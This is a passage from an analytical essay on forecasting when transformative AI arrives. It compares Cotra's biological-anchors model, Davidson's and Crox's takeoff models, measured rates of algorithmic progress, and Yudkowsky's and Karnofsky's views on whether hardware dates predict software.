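Cotra had even less evidence for the caps. She told Filan she had "basically nothing to go on" and had made up a cap for each anchor. If an anchor implied a low requirement, she assumed its algorithms had less room to improve. The caps matter little to her median, because they mostly take effect after 2060. The rate matters more. When Filan asked her to remove algorithmic progress entirely, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the chance by 2100 fell from about 80% to 60%.

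The model treats breakthroughs separately. Cotra began with a 10% chance that no anchor would be enough, and reduced it to 3% by 2100 to allow for new ideas that would make an impossible task possible. If that chance had stayed at 10%, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 would be about 70% instead of 80%. She didn't model breakthroughs that would make a low-compute anchor, such as the lifetime anchor, more likely to work in later decades.

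Cotra's model depends on her assumption that if developers using 2020 methods suddenly received some amount of computation within the biological range, they could learn to train a transformative model within a few years. She pointed out that someone who gives this assumption only a 10% chance of being true should, under her model, give transformative AI at most a 10% chance of arriving this century.

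### Davidson makes the rate depend on research

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not AI helps design them. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included that help in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), and argued that counting the mental work of AI systems below human level makes timelines shorter. He mainly wanted to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take less than three years.

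In Davidson's model, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do. His central estimates are that going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase.

Davidson calculated the rate of algorithmic progress from the resources that go into research. Each doubling of these inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He originally assumed that the inputs grow 18% a year, apart from population growth, which makes software about 23% more efficient each year:

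1.18^1.25 ≈ 1.23.

As AI does more of the research, the inputs grow faster, so algorithms improve faster and the next AI systems can do still more. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

The exchange rate between time and computation is no longer fixed in such a model. In one later run, algorithmic efficiency rises by six or seven orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. The same gain would take about 50 to 58 years at Cotra's middle rate. But most of this acceleration comes when AI can already do nearly all of the research, so it has little effect on when the first such systems arrive. The software lag depends more on the ordinary rate of progress before then.

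### The 2025 report card

In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with newer measurements from Epoch AI and found that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. The physical compute used in training was growing four- or fivefold a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year.

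To reproduce a threefold yearly gain in software, Crox left Davidson's returns at 1.25 and raised the growth of research inputs from 18% to 140% a year, which gives 2.4^1.25, or almost exactly 3. This makes the model match the measured rate, but it isn't evidence that research inputs grew by 140%. Crox noted that efficiency is much harder to measure than physical FLOP.

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson forecast software gains of about 30% a year, while the actual figure was about 200%. Both forecasters had been fairly accurate about spending and hardware prices. Alexander attributes the software error mainly to the AlexNet measurement, because later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, than on hard ones.

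The arithmetic supports him. Hernandez and Brown's halving time corresponds to a gain of 68% a year, so Cotra's rate would have been far too low even if she had used their halving time unchanged. In the worked example, undoing her adjustment takes five years off the date, and replacing the 68% with a threefold annual gain takes off another six, which gives 2036.

Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation, a change that Alexander's account leaves out. Davidson's model put it at 10³⁶ FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and Crox reduced it to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, estimated the effective compute behind those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute full automation would require.

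| Changes to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| New growth rates for hardware and software | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox also added slower growth in later years and tried different assumptions about current AI. His scenarios then ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. In Crox's runs, updating the software and hardware rates together moved the date forward by a little over five years, and it reached the late 2020s only with the lower requirement as well. Crox used conservative settings for the new rates, so their effect may be larger. But he admitted that the 2.5% figure is hard to base on evidence. If AI could do only 1% of the tasks, the requirement would be about 5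 × 10³², and a longer tail of difficult tasks would raise it much further.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander describes the distance in Cotra's forecast as about twelve orders of magnitude. That is roughly the distance from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the middle of her training requirement. If effective compute multiplies by g every year, the time to cross it is

t = 12 / log₁₀(g).

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Source of the rate | Years to cross |
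|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | Cotra's inputs after 2025, as in the worked example | 33 |
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's interactive model, in Crox's account | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | Cotra and Davidson, in Alexander's account | 21.6 |
| 8.3-fold | The 3.6-fold rate with software raised from 30% to 200% a year | 13 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's measurements, in Alexander's account | 11.7 |
| 12-fold | Epoch AI's measurements, in Crox's account | 11.1 |

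Alexander's two totals differ by 9.9 years, and correcting the software rate alone removes 8.6 of them. Applying the same correction to Crox's lower starting rate of 2.5 shortens the wait from 30 years to about 16, three-quarters of the total saving.

The rates for the original forecasts are less certain than those for the measurements. Cotra expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and then slow down, so a single yearly rate can't describe her whole forecast. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical computation alone, which is easy to confuse with the total he attributes to Cotra and Davidson.

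Faster software also reduces how much hardware developers need. At 3.6-fold growth with software improving 30% a year, algorithms supply about 2.5 of the twelve orders of magnitude, so the final training run would take more than 10³² physical FLOP. At 10.7-fold growth, algorithms supply about 5.6 orders, and the run would take between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰. Crox expected energy to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP, training data at about 10³⁰, and communication within data centres at about 10³¹. On those estimates, developers with the slower software rate would meet all three limits before they finished crossing the twelve orders of magnitude.

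The arithmetic leaves out most of the original models' complexity. It uses one requirement instead of a distribution over 22 orders of magnitude, and it has no caps. It keeps spending growth constant, although Crox expected growth in physical computation to slow after about 2030, when the largest projects would approach $1 trillion. It also ignores research done by AI systems, which would make the date earlier.

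Algorithmic efficiency may not act as a simple multiplier on computation. Crox suggested that an improvement might not carry over to later models, or that algorithms and computation might combine in a more complicated way. For example, if a better algorithm helps large models more than small ones, the same threefold gain won't apply to every training run.

### Critics of the inputs

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, but other critics accepted its structure and questioned the numbers. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model mainly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, because if computing power grew for long enough, developers could eventually produce intelligence even by a very wasteful method. Almost in passing, nostalgebraist added that Cotra had taken her algorithmic forecast from one paper about image classifiers, and that she had "spent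 time on the wrong things".

Alexander thinks nostalgebraist's main objection, about Moore's law, was wrong because AI seems likely to reach human level before the law fails. But he agrees with nostalgebraist's passing remark, which proved more important, that one or two inputs could decide the result.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also objected that using single values for the price and efficiency trends made her model overconfident. A distribution over the halving time would have shown how much the forecast date depended on it. In the worked example, the date is 2048 if the requirement halves every three years and 2036 if it falls by two-thirds every year. Cotra let users change these inputs, but she published probabilities of less than 10%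 for dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

Such a model can also fail because of its assumptions about hardware prices and spending. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked forecasters with good records to predict some of the same trends. Their answers implied that algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra assumed. But the forecasters expected hardware prices to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. Those inputs lower her model's probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to 20%. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* attributes most of the difference to prices and spending. The forecasters had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, which soon proved far too low, and this error outweighed their better guess about software.

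### Cotra's revisions

Cotra shortened her forecast before the newer measurements of software appeared. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she raised her probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

Cotra gave three main reasons for moving her median ten years earlier: AI might be transformative with less ability than she had supposed, developers might be able to train it on short tasks, and progress since 2020 had been surprisingly fast. The first two lower the starting requirement. A reader points out in a comment in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* that Cotra listed about five changes to the model, and that none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She therefore did not directly correct the input that Alexander later blamed for most of the error. In February 2026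 he guessed that her timelines had shortened again.

Later evidence also favours a lower requirement, though indirectly. Alexander cites tests by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. By early 2026, AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours and were approaching tasks that take a full day. Alexander concludes that the longest horizons in Cotra's model are unlikely to be necessary. METR measures what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizons concern the feedback during training. But Cotra had told Filan that she would give short horizons much more weight if models learned long tasks with less compute than she expected.

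Some newer forecasts use such measurements instead of comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, kept effective compute in its model but used METR's results to estimate how much of it developers need to build an "Automated Coder". It defines this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

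## How fast algorithms improve and whether that depends on hardware

Since Cotra's report, researchers have measured algorithmic progress in language models and across dozens of tests, and their estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about twofold to sixtyfold. Some researchers also think the gain from a better algorithm depends on how much computation the developer uses. If so, a forecaster can't project hardware and software separately and multiply the results, as the biological-anchors models do.

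### Measured rates

Katja Grace's 2013 review of six areas of computing, including chess programs, factoring and physics simulation, concluded that the gains from better algorithms had been between 50 and about 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. Christiano inferred from her results that computing requirements halved every 13 to 36 months, which is a 1.3- to 1.9-fold gain per year (2^(12/s) for a halving time of s months). Grace's data were noisy, and most came from hand-written programs.

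Trained systems have improved faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet halves every 9 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates a halving time of 8.4 months, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Both estimates have wide error bars, partly because developers used more compute while improving their algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

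Another difficulty is that a single test is useful for only a few years before models get nearly everything right. In their *Rosetta Stone* paper, Ho and colleagues therefore put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b.

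Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. These estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain in capability from compute alone, developers would have had to multiply their compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

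The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama families give rates of four- and fivefold a year, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Extra compute adds less capability in that family, which leaves more of the industry's progress to be explained by algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1- to 50-fold. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

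The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. The paper estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year by fitting a line through the 2023–2025 models that had reached each level with the least compute to date. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model looks efficient in comparison.

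All these figures for language models concern training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that the efficiency of running a model improves about threefold a year, and attributes most of this to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one.

| What researchers measured | Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Six areas of computing, up to 2013 | 13–36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
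| Training on ImageNet, from 2012 | 9 months (4–25) | 2.5-fold (1.4–8) |
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) |
| Training to a given capability, most capable models | 4.6 months (2.1 to no improvement) | 6-fold (1–50) |
| The same, best algorithms | 3.8 months (2.3–7.6) | 9-fold (3–40) |
| Catch-up training, 2023–2025 | 2–3 months | 16- to 60-fold |
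| Running a model of given ability | 7.6 months | 3-fold |

These differences affect a forecast less because developers are also using more physical compute. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Alexander's account, crossing the twelve orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast takes about 12 years when algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, 9 years at sixfold and 5 at sixtyfold.

### What each estimate counts

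Researchers choose different tasks, and algorithms improve more on some than on others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score that developers could reach on each of six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted their curves to older models and checked them against newer ones. The curves held on four of the benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising.

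Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which stage of training they cover. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, separates the two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic's successive models Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Measuring only pre-training loss would have shown almost no improvement.

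The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimated that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, but progress on measures of capability sped up much less.

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but required substantially more compute each time somebody used the model. An algorithm can therefore reduce the compute needed to train a model while raising the speed needed to run it, and Moravec and Kurzweil were trying to estimate the speed needed to run it.

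Better training data has a similar effect to a better algorithm, but researchers differ on whether to count it. The *Rosetta Stone* method includes it, because anything that raises capability at a given level of compute ends up in b. Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their total because they thought the available estimates were too uncertain. In one large comparison they cite, most older collections of web text were within a factor of three in efficiency, although the makers of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

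### Gains that need a bigger computer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older equivalents, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together they improved it about eightfold over an LSTM, a type of network common before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would predict nearly 22-fold. Even after allowing for things they hadn't tested, such as data, they could account for at most a hundredfold gain.

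They found most of the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. The transformer, which replaced the LSTM, was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which takes more compute. They extrapolated that its advantage would be 77-fold with 2017 compute budgets and, for an early version of the transformer, 352-fold with 2023 budgets. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which means the compute needed for a given result halves every 11 months. The transformer and the rule for dividing compute, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency.

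An old invention can look like continuing progress if its advantage grows with training compute. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is proportional to Fˣ, where F is training compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent transformers gain about 63% a year on the LSTM. These models' compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, so x is about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the advantage by 2.2, even if nobody invents anything. The researchers also measured the same models against an ordinary transformer and found a twofold advantage that did not grow from year to year.

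In a forecast, this means that an F-fold increase in hardware multiplies effective compute by F × F^0.35, so a thousandfold increase would raise it about 11,000-fold. A forecaster who separately adds the measured software trend would count part of that trend twice if hardware grew faster than before. If hardware stopped growing, much of the measured software progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years. At that rate, the compute required halves every 28 months, which is within the range that Cotra assumed. Her rate may have been about right for developers with a fixed compute budget, but her forecast was about developers whose budgets grew.

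The evidence for this is good but limited. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the 2023 figures are extrapolated from it to runs of about 10²² FLOP. More careful tuning at every size might show that LSTMs scale better than these experiments found. An earlier version of the results, quoted in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, put the 2017 advantage at 91-fold instead of 77-fold. But the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in scaling by 25% either way.

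*Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer with only about a fifth of the total gain, but warns that this share may be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could reduce the paper's estimate of the total gain about tenfold. The reduced total would still average about a twofold gain per year over eleven years.

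### Computation for experiments

An algorithm that works equally well at every scale still takes computation to discover. For this reason, Moravec thought computer power sets the pace of AI research, but he had no measurements. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations behind the pre-training of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

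However, Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But half of the innovations may account for much less than half of the progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few changes matter far more than the rest, and researchers may not recognise them in small experiments.

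AI companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of released models or to serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

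Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that little of this money pays for the final training of any one model. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. His co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that better training methods let models reach higher capability with the same compute or less (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), but a reply there notes that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". At the prices Cotra assumed for 2025, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $250 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual spending on compute at its latest rate.

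Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic finds better algorithms by running a large number of experiments. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the final training runs would then conclude that software was improving with little help from hardware, even though the research behind it used far more hardware than before.

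*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what drives progress at the frontier. It attributes most of that progress to a roughly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and only a 7.5-fold gain to algorithms that all developers share. Part of the difference is that the 7.5-fold figure excludes trade secrets, and developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. Outsiders also have to estimate how much compute companies use, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. In the *Rosetta Stone* formula, overestimating a new model's compute fivefold would hide about eleven months of algorithmic progress if the estimates for older models were correct.

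### The software term in recent forecasts

Some forecasts still assume that algorithms improve at a fixed rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats better algorithms as equivalent to more hardware and cites the sixfold estimate. A fixed rate makes the calculation easy, but it leaves out the dependence on scale and any help that AI gives to research.

The AI Futures Project's model calculates the rate of software improvement from how many experiments researchers can run and how well they choose them. The number of experiments depends on coding labour and compute. Improvements get harder to find as software gets better. AI assistants add coding labour at first, and later become better at choosing experiments.

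Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simpler formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

This is the kind of production function Hanson wanted from Moravec. For N researchers with computing power M each, it becomes N¹ × M^0.45, which meets both conditions Moravec's thesis needed. But the exponents are modelling assumptions, so they don't confirm the thesis.

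If AI makes a company's research labour four times as productive and compute stays fixed, software progress speeds up 2.1-fold, compared with fourfold if compute also quadruples. Without extra compute, a tenfold speed-up needs about 66 times the labour. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because in the formula enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If every useful experiment needs some minimum amount of computation, fixed compute limits how fast software can improve, however many AI assistants the company has.

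METR tried to measure the effect inside a company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute, and that counting that compute separately brings AI's own share below half.

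The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance was the main cause of the recent speed-up. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment, he notes that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have made the same change in training a year later. If so, a forecaster who treats the speed-up as the start of a feedback loop will expect far too much further acceleration.

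Davidson has considered how scale-dependent algorithms affect that loop. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models estimate the strength of the feedback as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, progress at constant compute keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates of r based on measured efficiency gains may be too high, because companies were also increasing their training compute, which made the new algorithms look better.

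Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new algorithms at 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson considers this a small correction and thinks companies compare algorithms often enough to keep it small.

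Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold could still change a forecast, because it reduces the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. The same proportional reduction would lower r in Davidson's 2023 model from 1.25 to 0.95, just below the threshold.

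## Whether a hardware date says anything about the software

Most of the forecasts so far start from an estimate of the brain's computing power and then make some allowance for software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks no allowance can make such a forecast reliable. Like McCarthy, he believes the obstacle is knowledge, and he concludes that the year in which computers match the brain is almost no guide to when anyone will know how to build a mind. If he is right, the software lag is measured from an arbitrary date.

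### Why matching the brain might mark no special date

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy, and an anonymous forecaster from 2006. The imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI by about 2010, which the real Moravec did not, but Yudkowsky's objections apply equally to Moravec's actual dates.

Yudkowsky argues that a skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses, because brains and AI programs use computation differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person can recognise at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence, with a vast number of neurons working in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence every second. One fast processor can do the jobs of a thousand slow ones in turn, but the slow ones can't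 always replace it, because each step may depend on the one before.

Yudkowsky also compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year computers could draw 20 watts, because we know too much about how brains and chips use energy. He thinks the same comparison sounds reasonable for computation only because we know so little about how a brain or a future AI would use it. He is right that two machines can need very different amounts of the same resource to do the same job, though the analogy is imperfect because more computation often improves a program, unlike more electricity alone.

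He next assumes that the computation needed for human-level AI depends on what the designers know. If programmers in 1960 had been given unlimited computing power, perhaps their quickest route to human-level AI would have been to rerun evolution, which he puts at 10⁴³ operations. Modern developers know about gradient descent, which trains a network by many small corrections, and he thinks this reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. More knowledge would reduce it further. So the hardware requirement falls while the available hardware grows, and human-level AI arrives when the available hardware meets the requirement.

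To predict when the crossing will happen, a forecaster needs to know how fast hardware improves, how fast knowledge grows, and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires. Yudkowsky's last premise is that only the hardware trend can be plotted. In 2007, for example, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models. Its designers had no standard way to use more computation to get a better answer by training one bigger model. A forecaster at the time could have known every future chip price without knowing that neural networks would provide a way.

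Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the past. By his reckoning, it implies that methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and that methods from 2006 could have reached professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute DeepMind's AlphaGo used. He found both implausible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on language models, since they found a much larger advantage for the transformer than the model implies.

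Yudkowsky declined to give a median date, but admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks how he can call its date too late while denying that it is even a rough upper limit. He grants that there is "some justice" in the objection. He thinks the method gives very little information about when AI will arrive, and he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

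### Karnofsky's bounds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had accepted many of these criticisms shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. He wrote in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra's model describes. He also agreed that the model ignores the difficulty of assembling training data and suitable tasks, which could delay AI, and breakthroughs that could bring it much sooner.

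He used the model to judge which dates would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs that might conceivably be needed by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. By 2100, they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
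|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

The probabilities depend partly on judgement. Karnofsky said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60–65%. He lowered the figure to 50% because he thought people who predict something so dramatic carry a burden of proof.

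This is a good answer to the objection that the brain comparison is useless, because it assumes much less than Cotra's median date does. It assumes only that at least one method would work at a price developers will eventually be able to pay. If they find a cheaper method first, AI comes earlier and the bound still holds. But the ranges are too wide to distinguish a software lag of ten years from one of thirty.

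Yudkowsky disputed even the smaller assumption. He suspected that if developers scaled up the 2020 GPT design with 2020 training methods, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for a GPT-4. AI models have since gone far past GPT-4, but developers also changed how they trained them, so nobody has tested his guess as he stated it.

### Does measurable progress answer Yudkowsky?

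In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges from the evidence available by early 2026 that better methods had acted as a multiplier on computation, as Cotra assumed, and not as a change that no efficiency figure could capture. She had, however, badly underestimated the multiplier. He finds only two sudden changes in the trends: training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The earlier change was already in Cotra's data, and he thinks the later one was too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

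Alexander does give Yudkowsky credit for a different argument. Yudkowsky reasoned that if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for something faster and probably find it, so AI would come before 2050 whether or not deep learning worked quickly. Alexander thinks this was basically right, and that deep learning did turn out to work quickly.

A 2026 LessWrong reply to Alexander objects that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement therefore came from a new way of using computation that Cotra's model didn't track. The reply also argues that averaging several anchors corrects for random error only if the method that produced them was sound. A reader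 answered that the gain from reasoning equaled about two years of progress, but that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't keep replacing larger training runs.

The dispute is partly about hindsight. Researchers could express the switch to reasoning models as an efficiency gain only after someone had made the switch. Yudkowsky had predicted that someone would eventually look back and find that everything since 2020 had followed a trend, but he said nobody could know in advance which one. Alexander's evidence shows that software progress can be measured in units of computation, but not that anyone could have forecast its rate. Cotra's largest error was in that rate, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could plot.

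### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who say that AI depends on hardware may be making any of three claims, and Yudkowsky's objections don't affect them equally.

One claim is that brain-scale hardware is *necessary* for human-level AI. If so, human-level AI can't arrive before the hardware date, and the software lag can't be negative. Yudkowsky rejects this claim because he thinks a good enough design would need less computation than a brain. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He accepts a weaker claim, that designers with a given amount of knowledge need some minimum amount of hardware.

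A serial forecast needs the stronger claim that the hardware is sufficient after a delay, so that human-level AI follows within ten or twenty years. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He and Shulman found that in many fields the link between hardware and AI performance was fairly weak, and that better software often produced bigger jumps. None of the forecasters who claimed a fixed delay derived its length from evidence about how discoveries happen.

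The remaining claim is that more hardware makes the discovery *more likely each year*. Shulman defended a similar claim in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He pointed out that more computing power had helped AI researchers directly, by making programs perform better, and indirectly, by allowing more experiments and making computation-heavy algorithms worthwhile. Computing power had also grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He concluded that a forecast should include labour and time as well as hardware, but that hardware deserves the most attention.

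Yudkowsky's account supports this claim more than his conclusion suggests. If designers with more hardware can succeed with less knowledge, each improvement in hardware increases the chance that somebody already knows enough. He wrote that training ever-larger networks had already considerably reduced how much researchers needed to know.

### A yearly chance of discovery

If hardware only makes discovery more likely, the length of the lag depends on the chance of finding the software each year. As an invented example, suppose nobody has found the software by the hardware date, and the chance of finding it in the next year is 2%. Suppose also that computing power for a fixed budget doubles every 18 months, or grows about tenfold in five years, and that each tenfold increase doubles the yearly chance. The chance is then 4% after five years, 8% after ten and 16% after fifteen.

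To find the probability that the software is still missing after n years, multiply together the chances of failing in each year:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

The table gives the probability that somebody has found the software. It includes a case in which extra hardware doesn't change the yearly chance of finding it and one in which every tenfold increase in hardware quadruples that chance.

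| Years after the hardware date | Hardware makes no difference | Tenfold hardware doubles the chance | Tenfold hardware quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|
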